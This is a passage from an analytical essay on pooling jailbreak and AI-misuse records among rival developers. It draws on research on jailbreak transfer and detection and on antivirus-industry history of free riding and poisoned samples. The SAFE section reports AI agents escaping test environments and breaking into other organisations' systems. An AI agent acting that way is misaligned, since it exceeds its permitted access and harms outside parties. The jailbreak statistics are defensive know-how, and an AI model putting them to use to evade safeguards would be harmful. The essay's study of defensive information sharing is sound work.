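Adding more members doesn't guarantee more new information either. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) followed the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group with over 4,000 members, and found that it mostly collected what industry sources already had. In the study, existing defences already covered 58.4% of the domains on the group's blocklist at the time of listing. They covered only 25.1% of the domains related to COVID-19, the group's reason for existing, but those made up less than 4% of the list. A pool's organisers should therefore count the records that were new to recipients, since the total number of records is a poor measure of the benefit.

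It is unclear how well these figures apply to AI misuse. The comparison is fairly close for network addresses and account details. I expect much higher overlap for jailbreaks if developers compare techniques, because there are far fewer techniques than network addresses and attackers copy them from each other. If developers compared exact prompts instead, they might find almost no overlap even after seeing the same technique many times.

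### How often a jailbreak carries over to another model

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that a jailbreak was more likely to work on a second model if it worked strongly on the first and if the two models were similar. The study tested 20 downloadable models from three families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. It combined 33 jailbreak techniques with 313 harmful requests, gave all 10,329 resulting prompts to each model ten times, and used another model to score how harmful and helpful the answers were.

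The researchers used 10,000 ordinary prompts to measure how similar the models were. For each model, they worked out which prompts had the most similar internal representations, then checked how far these groupings matched between models. For the most similar pairs of models, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a good guide to its success on the other, but for less similar pairs it was sometimes a poor one. Rival developers are unlikely to show each other their models' internals, but they can easily record how many times out of ten a jailbreak worked. A developer who receives that record could then start with the strongest jailbreaks.

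Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) estimate the carry-over rate more directly in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 75 models that other researchers had trained, three on each of 25 collections of data. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models. They tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts on each model, 20 times per prompt, and called a prompt reliable against a model if the model failed to refuse in at least 18 of the 20 tries.

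Of the prompts that were reliable on one model, 75.0% were also reliable on a copy with reordered safety training, 60.9% on a model from a separate training run on the same data, and 58.7% on a model trained on different data. So most of the loss came from repeating the training run, and also changing the data made little difference. If this also holds for large models, a developer that trains a successor from scratch should retest its own old jailbreaks almost as thoroughly as those from rivals.

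With a carry-over rate of 58.7% and independent observations, the five developers in the calculation would reach between 71% and 79% coverage, depending on whether carry-over varies by pattern or by record. The rate may be too low because the nine-in-ten threshold is strict. A prompt that works 95% of the time on one model and 85% on another counts as a failure to carry over. Chang and colleagues found that the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked about 92% as often on a model trained on different data. But the rate may also be too high, because their models had only a billion parameters, were easy to jailbreak, and all had the same kind of safety training, while models from rival companies differ in more ways.

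*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, gives a lower figure. It tested how well several attack methods transfer, and the best transferred about 43% of the time on average. Using 43% in the calculation gives pooled coverage of 62% to 72%. This may still be too high for a typical jailbreak, because the other methods transferred less often.

A record can be useful even if the exact prompt fails on the recipient's model, because an attacker might soon find a version that works, or because the attempt helps to identify an abusive account. Abuse indicators such as payment details don't depend on the model, so they help whenever the same person uses both services. I'm not aware of any good estimate of how often that happens.

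### How quickly a detector can use a record

A useful record protects a developer only after the developer has built it into its defences. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a developer can defend against jailbreaks after seeing very few examples. They assumed that the developer had seen one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 similar prompts per strategy, and they trained a safety classifier on these prompts and ordinary requests.

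The classifier cut the success rate of new attacks that used the same strategies by a factor of more than 240. For variants it hadn't seen in training, such as the same strategy with a different encoding, the factor was more than 15. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. Without the extra prompts, about 12% of attacks across both groups succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with them.

The results are from 2024 models and well-known attacks, so the exact numbers may not hold today. But if one example often suffices, a member needs only one good record of each technique, and more versions of a familiar jailbreak add very little. This is also why the five-developer calculation counts patterns rather than prompts.

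In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how well a jailbreak detector works as attacks change. Their dataset has about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained the detector on the first month and set it to flag one harmless request in a thousand. Without retraining, it caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the period. When they retrained it every week, using its own verdicts as labels, it caught 99.7%, which was as good as retraining with human labels.

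This worked less well with only one week of labelled data at the start. The following results are for a false positive rate of 0.3%.

| Retraining schedule | Caught, using the detector's own labels | Caught, using human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 95.5% | – |
| Every two months | 95.5% | 99.6% |
| Every month | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| Every week | 97.3% | 99.8% |

A new or small developer would probably have few labelled jailbreaks of its own, so labelled examples from a shared pool could help it more than they would help a developer that already has a good detector.

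The 99.7% figure probably makes detection look too easy. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks were drawn at random from 76 posted on one website, each paired with a different harmful request, so the retrained detector was often tested on jailbreaks it had already seen. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector and weren't trying to get around it.

The detector did much worse on unfamiliar attacks. On jailbreaks generated by two automated methods that weren't in the dataset, it caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that produced harmful answers. A separate system, which tested whether a suspicious prompt would also get the model to answer other harmful requests, caught 51% and 79% but raised more false alarms on ordinary traffic. This suggests that shared records would be most valuable for new techniques, which a developer's own detector is likely to miss and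 can't learn from until someone identifies them.

### Could developers manage without a pool?

A sceptic could use these results to make a good case against pooling. Models differ, so perhaps half of the jailbreaks a developer receives won't work on its own model. A developer can patch against most attacks soon after it first notices them. Classifiers generalise to rewordings and can keep up with gradual change if they are retrained on the developer's own traffic. Much of the remaining information is already public. Swanda and colleagues at Cisco collect new attacks every night from research papers, security blogs and similar sources.

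Poor records also waste time. For their 2020 comparison, Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who used paid threat feeds. The head of one internet provider's security team said one feed had negative value because its alarms took time to investigate and were mostly false.

I think this case is strong for common jailbreaks and much weaker for new or very harmful ones. A developer can patch an attack quickly only after it notices the attack, and each developer in the calculation misses 60% of attacks. When a single success could cause serious harm, such as by producing usable instructions for a weapon, noticing it afterwards may be too late. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that rapid response may be inadequate in such cases. A record from a rival at least gives other developers a chance to fix the problem before their own first failure.

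The sceptic's case also treats each developer separately, but an attacker who fails on one model can try another. Suppose a pattern works on each of the five models until that model's developer learns of it. Without a pool, the chance that all five developers have noticed it is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so an attacker willing to try every model will almost always find one that works. With a pool, all five are protected if any one of them notices the pattern, which happens 92% of the time. If each developer notices 70% of common patterns and 10% of rare ones, the chance that all five are protected is 8% without a pool and 70% with one. Pooling therefore does much more to stop a persistent attacker than each member's average coverage suggests.

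It's unclear how often attackers switch. They can, since replacement accounts are cheap, and Anthropic's fake dating app case involved several developers' models. *SoK* also warns that attackers can develop jailbreaks on advanced models and use them on weaker ones with poorer safeguards. But many abusers may give up or stay with a service they know, in which case the 1% figure exaggerates the problem.

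Attackers can also avoid the pool's members altogether by running a downloadable model. Pooling would then mostly move the abuse elsewhere. It would still reduce abuse on tasks that only the members' models can do, which are probably the tasks where misuse is most worrying.

Two developers could replace many of these guesses with measurements by running a small trial. Each would list the techniques it had noticed in the same month, with the date it first saw each one, and they would count the matches. Suppose each lists 100 techniques and 80 match. Each then receives 20 that it didn't have. Its staff would check those for mistakes and try each one several times on its current model with all safeguards running. If half of them work, the developer has learned of ten weaknesses in a month, and it can use the dates on the 80 matches to work out how much sooner it could have fixed those. It can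 then compare these benefits with the hours its staff spent on the trial.

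## Setting the terms of membership among competitors

A trial between two companies is easy to keep fair because each can see what the other contributed. In a larger pool, a company can draw on everyone's records and contribute none of its own. It saves the cost of finding threats and can undersell rivals who pay for it. Economists call this free riding. Membership rules have to limit free riding enough that contributors keep sharing, but they don't have to eliminate it.

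### What a free rider saves

In the five-developer calculation, pooling raised each member's coverage from 40% to about 92%, but members would still be tempted to stop contributing. If one closed its investigations team, it would save the team's entire budget and still receive what the other four found, so its coverage would fall only to about 87%. The other four would also fall to about 87%, without saving anything. If all but one member closed their teams, everyone would have 40%.

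Developers are less tempted to stop looking for attacks themselves when many attacks work on only one model. If half of them do, a developer that keeps looking covers about 66% of the attacks it faces, while one that stops covers about 44%, because nobody else will find the attacks specific to its model. Antivirus companies have less of this incentive to keep looking, since a malicious Windows program usually works just as well on a rival's customers.

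But a developer can also keep looking and stop sharing. It then loses no coverage, and it avoids the work of preparing records and the embarrassment of showing rivals where its safeguards failed. This is probably the more likely problem among AI developers, and it is harder to prove because the other members can't easily distinguish a company that found nothing from one that withheld its findings.

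### VirusTotal changes its rules

By 2016, paying subscribers could connect their own software to VirusTotal's database. A security product could look up a suspicious file there and show customers the result as the vendor's own. According to SecurityWeek's *VirusTotal Policy Change Rocks Anti-Malware Industry*, some newer vendors did this while contributing nothing. They called themselves "next-generation" and advertised machine learning and behaviour monitoring as a replacement for signatures. Luis Corrons of the antivirus company Panda complained that they told customers antivirus was dead while relying on it. Some also cited VirusTotal's results as evidence that older products missed malware, although the engines on VirusTotal lack some features of the full products.

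In *All in for security*, Genes, the chief technology officer of Trend Micro, also objected to newer vendors using older companies' results to train machine-learning detectors that they then sold. Training such a detector requires a large collection of reliably labeled files, and newer vendors could get the labels by looking up the older companies' verdicts. Trend Micro received roughly 700,000 files a day and paid people to check its automated verdicts, because customers wouldn't accept many false positives.

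On 4 May 2016, VirusTotal announced that scanning companies would have to add their engine to its public service before they could receive other companies' results. A company adding a new engine also had to show a certification or independent reviews from testers who followed the practices of AMTSO, the industry's standards body for product tests. In the same announcement, VirusTotal told users not to use its results to compare antivirus products or to deceptively discredit a competitor, and said it would cut off anyone who wouldn't comply.

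The new rule restricted access to verdicts but not to files, which made a big difference to who was affected. Silicon UK's *VirusTotal Policy Change Sparks Battle Between Security's 'Old Guard' And New Generation* relays a Reuters report in which unnamed sources called Palo Alto Networks one of the free riders. Palo Alto replied that it would still receive every sample and had never relied on the verdicts. SentinelOne, a newer vendor, said it had already moved to another supplier. VirusTotal didn't name any companies, so it isn't clear how many others lost access.

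SentinelOne accused VirusTotal of giving in to established vendors that feared competition. Its chief executive, Tomer Weingarten, raised the possibility of "an orchestrated coup" but conceded that nobody might ever know. The newer vendors also had a reasonable technical complaint, because VirusTotal mostly checked files without running them. A product that worked by watching a program's behaviour would therefore look worse there than on a customer's machine. And because AMTSO consisted almost entirely of antivirus vendors and testing firms, newcomers would have to meet standards that their competitors had helped to write. SecurityWeek expected the rules to shut most of them out.

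The older companies replied that VirusTotal had always been an exchange and was now enforcing its original terms. Alex Eckelberry, a board member of the security company Malwarebytes and an adviser to AMTSO, predicted that companies using VirusTotal "as a crutch" would see their detection rates fall.

SecurityWeek's *Endpoint Security Wars* reports that in little more than three months, four of the newer companies, CrowdStrike, Invincea, Carbon Black and Palo Alto Networks, had joined AMTSO and agreed to follow the new rules. Invincea's chief executive, Anup Ghosh, took the older companies' side. He said that Invincea benefited from training its software on VirusTotal's samples and should give something back, and called it "patently unfair" for newer vendors to take from the contributors while attacking them in public. Cylance, another newer vendor, had not joined but was considering it.

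The article also suggests that VirusTotal acted because it was increasingly worried that the older vendors would withdraw their engines, which would have left it with no service to offer. AMTSO's general manager, Dennis Batchelder, said the announcement surprised AMTSO, which is some evidence against a coup, though he had an obvious reason to say so. AMTSO then drafted recommendations that old and new vendors follow the same rules, share samples with each other and not use VirusTotal in marketing. These recommendations probably made it easier for newcomers to join without appearing to surrender.

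VirusTotal's rule was easy to enforce because anyone could see whether a company's engine was on the site. But the rule only required companies to supply an engine, not to share their samples. Van Liebergen and colleagues later found that one large company had never submitted most of its malicious files, which shows how much a member in good standing can withhold. AI developers would find even the engine requirement hard to copy, because attackers could practise against a safety classifier on a public site.

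### Points for contributions

The Cyber Threat Alliance, whose members sell security products to other companies, requires each member to share a minimum amount of information. Fortinet, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Symantec started it informally in 2014, and it became a formal organisation in February 2017, with Cisco and Check Point as additional founders. Palo Alto Networks' *The Cyber Threat Alliance* (2017) defends a strict rule against free riding, less than a year after Reuters' sources accused the company of doing it. It argues that in most exchanges the large companies supply most of the information and come to resent the small ones. The alliance therefore required every member to contribute daily and removed those that didn't.

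Michael Daniel, the alliance's president, explained the scoring in Computerworld Australia's *Cyber Threat Alliance says it's good to share* (2017). An algorithm gave a member five points for each observable, such as a network address or a malware file, that the alliance hadn't seen before. Each piece of context, such as the group behind an attack or the industry it targeted, earned another ten. Each member had to earn at least 10,000 points a day.

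A new address without context would earn 5 points, while the same address with three pieces of context would earn 35. A member could therefore meet the daily minimum with 2,000 addresses without context or 286 with it. This gives analysts a good reason to explain what they send, and members a reason to submit early, before someone else submits the same item.

As Daniel described it, the formula didn't reward members for being right or for reporting serious threats. A member short of points could attach the same generic label, such as "targets banks", to hundreds of addresses. It could also submit every disposable domain from one spam campaign as a separate item, or copy new items from public lists. Members would have little reason to confirm each other's reports, though confirmation is often what a recipient needs most. If points don't carry over, a daily minimum could also lead a company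 with 30,000 points' worth of material to spread it over three days, which would delay the warnings. There is no evidence that members did these things, and Daniel expected to refine the algorithm as the alliance learned what members found useful.

The alliance produces more than 3.5 million indicators a month, according to an opinion piece by Jenkins for the news site CyberScoop. The evidence of benefit comes mostly from people involved in the alliance. Palo Alto Networks reported in 2017 that many members found 40–50% of the shared data new to them, and that in one case a single shared sample helped a member prevent attacks on 29 organisations. If 40–50% was new, those members already had at least half of what they received, a much larger overlap than Bouwman and colleagues found between the two expensive commercial feeds they compared. This may be because large security companies see much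 of the same traffic, or because the points system awards as many points for being first with something obvious as for a rare discovery.

Some useful contributions don't fit a formula. During the 2017 attack by WannaCry, fast-spreading malware that locked victims' files, many defenders searched for the emails they assumed had delivered it. The alliance's members shared what they had seen and found that none of them had come across any such emails. Daniel considered this one of the alliance's early successes, but the absence of emails isn't an observable, and it's hard to see how an algorithm would score it.

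Daniel has since made a more general case for sharing between rivals in *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge* (2025), which argues that companies compete mainly on how they analyse and act on information, so they lose little by sharing raw data. AI developers should find this easier to accept than security companies do, because few customers choose a model for its developer's collection of jailbreaks. But some customers care about safety, and a developer that marketed its model as hard to jailbreak would be reluctant to send rivals a list of jailbreaks that work on it.

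### The agreement between six AI developers

The Frontier Model Forum chose a looser arrangement than either of these. In March 2025, all six of its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement. According to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it had already shared information less formally by alerting researchers at other firms to jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and to OpenAI's threat reports.

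The agreement covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them. Members can share information about who is responsible and what methods they use.
- Capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously.

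The agreement is meant for serious risks to national security and public safety, so it would probably miss a lot of ordinary abuse. In the invented example of the invoice fraudster, the jailbreak would count as a vulnerability. The payment card might count as a sign of a threat, since a jailbreak arguably manipulates the model. If the fraudster had written the same invoices without a jailbreak, the card wouldn't clearly fit any category. But a narrow scope keeps down the number of low-value records and lets the forum bring together the staff who work on each risk.

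The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared information. Members may use it to improve threat detection, monitoring and safeguards, to evaluate models, and to look for weaknesses in their own systems. They may also use it to plan for incidents, do safety research and write internal safety policies. Finally, they may use it to train models to close known safety gaps, including by generating synthetic data, so a member can turn a rival's jailbreak into examples for its own safety training.

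This list appears to rule out the kind of marketing that angered the antivirus companies, although it doesn't mention marketing. Such a list would be much harder to enforce for information about capabilities of concern. Suppose a developer warns its rivals that a change in training made its model far better at finding software flaws. The rivals' researchers can use the warning to prepare safeguards, but they will still know about the change when they plan their next training run. Members that expect this will probably describe such capabilities vaguely or late.

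*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published by the Frontier Model Forum in February 2026, reports that members shared information in the covered categories during the first year, including whole repositories of jailbreaks. It also reports that the forum used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets and guidance on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology or cybersecurity. In May the forum called the first year's results "promising" and credited the sharing with concrete improvements at member firms.

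Neither account gives the number of records, the share that was new to recipients, or how long recipients took to fix a weakness. Neither mentions a duty to contribute. An outsider therefore can't tell whether all six members share regularly or one or two supply nearly everything. The forum could publish totals for each category and a median time to fix without helping attackers much. Six companies that meet regularly may not need a points system, since each will have some idea of who contributes, but they would still benefit from seeing the counts.

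Admitting more companies will make informal judgement less reliable. The Frontier Model Forum plans to try sharing with frontier developers that aren't members and to explore sharing with governments. For full membership, the forum's *Membership* requires evidence that a company can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, a public record on safety and a willingness to contribute to the forum's mission. A small developer could meet the last two requirements but not the first.

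### Using the channel against copying

Members also seem to have used the forum to protect their products. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reports that the three companies were sharing information through the forum to detect adversarial distillation, or training a model on a rival's answers in breach of the rival's terms. The copying operation that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba is an example. The report relies on people familiar with the matter, and the forum's own brief a month later doesn't mention copying. The report is plausible, but it doesn't establish whether the companies used the March 2025 agreement or a separate arrangement.

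Distillation could fit the agreement's wording, because operators who open thousands of fraudulent accounts are gaining unauthorised access to a model, which the agreement counts as a threat. Developers also have a safety reason to stop them, since a copy may acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. But developers would want to stop copying even if the copies were safe, because cheap copies take their customers.

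The commercial motive may reduce free riding. Each developer loses money to copying, so each has a reason to staff the channel and answer messages quickly. Much of the evidence of copying, such as payment patterns and networks of fake accounts, also appears in other misuse cases. A team that learns to exchange this evidence within hours to stop copying could do so just as quickly when someone seeks help with a weapon.

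The disadvantage of including distillation cases is that these commercial disputes could crowd out the rest. A developer can count the requests that a copying operation sends and estimate the lost revenue, but it can't see the benefit of a prevented attack. Admitting new members also becomes more awkward. A company that members suspect of copying might be the one whose users most need better safeguards, and it would have good reason to doubt that the forum was judging its application on safety alone. Agreements between competitors to act against another competitor also raise antitrust questions. At a minimum, the forum should count distillation cases separately, so that members don't mistake more reports of copying for an improvement in safety.

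### A more open proposal

In August 2026, a much larger group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, proposed a different kind of exchange. The chip company NVIDIA had launched the alliance the month before, and it had grown to more than 120 organisations. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents the alliance's draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat, NVIDIA and Hugging Face, a site that hosts downloadable models, helped to write the draft.

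SAFE mainly covers what AI agents do wrong, while the forum's agreement also covers what people do to models. Earlier in the year, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Hugging Face, a contributor to the draft, was one of the victims, as Cybersecurity Dive notes.

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) sets out the proposed duties. Members would report any case in which an AI system got into someone else's system without permission, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it wasn't allowed to. They would also report some near misses. An incident would count even if the agent believed it was in a simulation. Members would have to keep the evidence, including prompts, permissions and a log of the agent's actions.

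| Deadline | What a SAFE member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organisations affected |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish preliminary facts, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Report on what it has fixed |

Developers, businesses that deploy models, cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure could take part in SAFE, and governments could observe. It would look for recurring failures and publish recommendations, and possibly detection rules and tests that anyone could reuse. Companies outside the group would benefit without contributing, which the drafters evidently accept. A published test doesn't become less useful when more people run it, although attackers could read it too.

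The duty to report depends on events, so a member that has no incidents owes nothing. This is fairer to small companies than a daily quota, but a developer that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents and have more to report, while one that rarely looks can honestly report none. The problem is worse for near misses, which nobody outside the company would notice and which may be the most valuable incidents to share. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) that companies don't publish cases in which an agent tests a boundary and fails to get through, even though others running similar systems could learn from them.

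A company that reports candidly also takes a legal risk, because the draft offers no formal protection for the company's disclosures. NVIDIA's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been very little pushback and that companies wanted to share. That may be true of companies commenting on a draft, but the decision will be harder when they have to describe their own agent's break-in within four business days.

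The alliance's membership is another weakness, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were absent when it launched, according to Tom's Hardware. The Stack reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company stayed out because of concerns about people turning downloadable models into weapons. NVIDIA handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation in September, which may reassure companies that didn't want to join a supplier's project, but it doesn't address Amodei's objection. Microsoft and Amazon belong to both the alliance and the forum, so they could share lessons between the two where confidentiality rules permit.

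### Choosing a rule for AI developers

An exchange for AI misuse could require equal contributions, score each member's contributions, or let small developers join without contributing. To compare these options by extending the earlier calculation, suppose the five large developers each still notice 40% of attack patterns, and ten small developers each notice 5% because they have fewer users and investigators. As before, assume that developers notice patterns independently and that every record is useful to everyone, which makes all the figures optimistic.

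| Rule and response | Coverage of each large developer | Coverage of each small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal contributions, which the small developers can't meet | 92% | 5% |
| Free access, and the small developers share what they find | 95% | 95% |
| Free access, but the small developers share nothing | 92% | 93% |
| Free access and small developers share, but one large developer stops looking | 92% | 92% |

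In this example, requiring equal contributions lowers the small developers' coverage by 90 points without benefiting the large ones, even though it sounds fair. Attackers who fail on the large developers' models could target the small developers' instead. A rule based on the number of records would also encourage padding, since a member can generate hundreds of rewordings of one jailbreak in minutes.

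Free access does far more for total coverage, and the large developers gain three points if the small ones share what they find. But ten small contributors add about as much as one large one, so the gain disappears if free access leads even one large developer to stop investigating, as the last row shows. The exemption therefore needs a clear limit, such as a number of users or an amount of revenue, and should taper off above it. Otherwise a developer just under the limit would have a reason to delay building an investigations team.

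Open-weight developers, which publish their models for download, need different terms. They can't see what people do with a copy on a private computer, so they have few account traces to share, and they can't fix copies already downloaded. Full jailbreak texts would therefore help them less than other developers, while a leak would hurt their users more. They could make better use of detection rules and training examples, which they can apply to their next model or pass on to companies that host the current one. In return, they could offer versions of their models that won't change, so that members could repeat each other's experiments.

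Scoring suits large developers better, but the Cyber Threat Alliance's formula would need several changes. An AI exchange could award points for each technique, with nothing extra for rewordings. It could award them only after an outside body had reproduced the result, and add points for each other member whose model the jailbreak worked on. Surplus points should carry over to later months, so that members don't gain by holding records back.

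The exchange could also give more points for more dangerous jailbreaks. In November 2026 the forum released a preliminary scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) likens it to CVSS, the standard scale for rating the severity of software flaws. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, the scale combines scores for how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easy the jailbreak is to use and how easy it is to discover. The forum is still testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and is taking public comments until 21 December.

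These ratings measure danger, not the value of a contribution. A jailbreak that is easy to discover is presumably more dangerous, but rivals are also more likely to know about it already. A points system that copied the scale would give extra points for the records that recipients need least. The system could instead use the two capability scores and leave out ease of discovery, or count ease of discovery only when other members confirm that they hadn't seen the technique.

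A simpler duty could apply to every member regardless of size. Whenever the exchange circulates a technique, each member would test it on its own current model and report the result to the outside body. Even a developer with no investigators could do this in a few hours. The outside body could then measure how often jailbreaks carry over between commercial models and easily identify any member that never responded. Because members would report only to that body, they wouldn't reveal their current weaknesses to rivals.

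Combining three terms of membership seems better than relying on any one. Large developers would have to share what they find, small ones would get rules and descriptions free, and everyone would report test results. Paying a fee shouldn't replace contributing, because the subscribers that antivirus companies complained about in 2016 were already paying. The outside body should also write the entry requirements before anyone applies, since newcomers will reasonably distrust standards that their competitors control.

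Membership rules will be hardest to enforce against the largest member. VirusTotal could withhold verdicts from newer vendors because those vendors needed the older companies' data more than the older companies needed theirs. A developer with far more users than its rivals needs their data less than they need its data, so threatening to expel it would mostly frighten the other members. It might still stay for earlier warnings about rare, severe attacks, or because regulators and customers expect it to. The other members could encourage it to stay by sending it only the records its own systems are likely to have missed.

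## Checking shared records before acting on them

Membership rules can persuade developers to contribute, but an honest member can still contribute a mistake. If other members act on the mistake without checking it, it reaches their customers too. This happened repeatedly to antivirus companies, and in at least two cases a competitor set up the test that exposed it.

### How harmless files came to count as malware

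In January 2010, Kaspersky showed journalists in Moscow how easily other antivirus companies picked up its verdicts. Later reports say the experiment used either 10 files or 20. According to the company's own account, Securelist's *On the way to better testing*, Kaspersky created 20 harmless files, added a fake detection for 10 of them, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal over a few days. After ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging the 10 files Kaspersky had labelled.

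Kaspersky had borrowed the idea from a German computer magazine. The magazine created one clean file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged the file as malware.

These tests don't prove that every company copied. Kaspersky conceded that some of the detections probably came from aggressive heuristics, which flag files for looking suspicious. Its account gives no results for the ten unlabelled files, which would have helped to show how many detections did. *Kaspersky Virus Total and Unacceptable Shortcuts* (2010), a reply from its rival ESET, adds that several companies flagged only one or two of the files.

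In March 2010, the antivirus company Panda published a harmless file that its servers deliberately flagged, so that customers could test their connection to them. On 20 March, Kaspersky began to flag the file as Bredolab, an unrelated piece of malware. By mid-May, another 22 engines were flagging it, 14 of them as Bredolab, according to a dated list from Panda. Companies that analysed the file themselves might have found it suspicious, but they would have been very unlikely to choose the same wrong name, which suggests that some copied the detection. Kaspersky had removed its signature by early June.

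Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, ran a similar test without adding a false label. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that it sent two slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were harmless. Seven products flagged them immediately, and a week later half of the products did. Dr.Web never flagged the files, so the first seven products can't have copied its verdict and probably reacted to the modifications. The spread over the following week looks more like copying. Sharov described the test more than three years afterward, and the article doesn't name the laboratory or the products.

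Product tests encouraged companies to follow each other's verdicts. Some testers scanned hundreds of thousands of files and couldn't check them all, so they relied partly on how many products flagged each file. If other products flagged a harmless file, a company that correctly ignored it could appear to have missed a threat.

Copying also saves work. Some commenters on the KrebsOnSecurity article defended it, arguing that no company can analyse every new file, so companies that trust each other should divide the files up. That is reasonable, but it only works if some company actually analyses each file. A verdict on VirusTotal didn't show whether the company had analysed the file or copied another company's verdict.

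### Files built to mislead

By 2012, someone was exploiting this weakness. For several months, Kaspersky received slightly altered copies of popular programs, including the Steam games client and the Chinese chat program QQ, through VirusTotal and similar channels. Whoever altered them had inserted malicious code where automated systems would look for it, so Kaspersky's systems stored the copies as malware. When the programs' real owners released updates in November, Kaspersky's systems flagged the updates as malware too because they closely resembled the stored copies.

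Microsoft had the same problem a few months later. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) describes how the company received hundreds of harmless files one day in March 2013, each containing fragments of signatures from Microsoft and other antivirus companies. The next day, Microsoft's products began to flag a Brother printer installer, an Epson program and a file utility. The errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft took eight hours to correct them.

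The attack exploited two automated steps. First, the signature fragments caused the doctored files to be classified as malware. Microsoft's system then generated a new signature from each file's contents. Because nearly all of those contents came from a legitimate program, the new signature also matched that program.

In *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, Batchelder and Jia (2013) counted about 300 such files by mid-April and about 2,000 junk files after that. The sender used Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Many antivirus companies wrote signatures for these files and passed the files on to others. Two of the files ended up in a test collection at AV-Test, a testing firm, so a product could have lost marks for correctly ignoring them.

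In October 2013, antivirus companies met privately at a conference in Berlin to compare what they had seen. They considered whether another antivirus company was responsible, or whether a skilled malware author was learning how to avoid detection, but they didn't identify anyone.

### The accusation against Kaspersky

In August 2015, Reuters reported that two former Kaspersky employees had accused the company of tricking rivals, including Microsoft, AVG and Avast, into flagging harmless files. They said it had done this for more than ten years, mostly between 2009 and 2013. According to them, Kaspersky researchers spent weeks or months studying a rival's detector, then added malicious code to common programs and sent them to VirusTotal anonymously. They also said Eugene Kaspersky, the company's co-founder, had ordered some of the attacks, partly to retaliate against smaller companies that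 copied its work.

Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied running a secret campaign against competitors. It described the 2010 test as a one-time experiment with 20 useless files, which it had made public and shared with the media. It also pointed out that it was itself a victim in 2012, and told Reuters it believed no antivirus company was behind the attacks, because such attacks would hurt the whole industry. In *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, Eugene Kaspersky (2015) called the accusations complete nonsense and objected that Reuters had published them without evidence.

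Nobody has publicly established who made the files, or whether one group made them all. The former employees said they were among the few who knew about the operation, but they declined to give details of any specific attack. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the Microsoft incident. Avast's chief operating officer suspected that malware writers were making trouble for the industry for fun. Sharov, who had no obvious reason to protect a competitor, wasn't convinced that Kaspersky had attacked anyone. The 2010 experiment shows that Kaspersky understood the weakness, but by then anyone who had read about the experiment understood it too.

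Dennis Batchelder, who led Microsoft's response and later ran AMTSO, told his staff not to look for the culprit. He thought the real problem was that the industry's systems relied on trust. AI developers who share records should take the same view and use checks that work even when the sender is dishonest or careless.

### When ten verdicts amount to one opinion

Waiting until several companies agree works well as a safeguard if they reach their verdicts independently. Suppose 1% of new files are malicious, and each engine flags 90% of malicious files and 5% of harmless ones. A file flagged by one engine has about a 15% chance of being malicious. If a second, independent engine also flags it, the chance rises to about 77%. But if ten products run the same engine, they will all flag the file, and the chance will still be about 15%.

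*Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) measured how independent the engines on VirusTotal are. The researchers chose 14,423 Windows program files that VirusTotal first received on 31 August 2018. About half had been flagged by at least one engine. The researchers then had 65 engines rescan every file daily for 396 days.

The engines changed their verdicts about 2.6 million times. More than two-thirds of these changes were part of brief reversals, in which an engine changed its verdict and then changed it back, usually the next day. A company that copies a verdict may therefore copy a mistake that the original engine is about to correct. Most changes coincided with an update to the engine, but 15% occurred with no recorded change to it.

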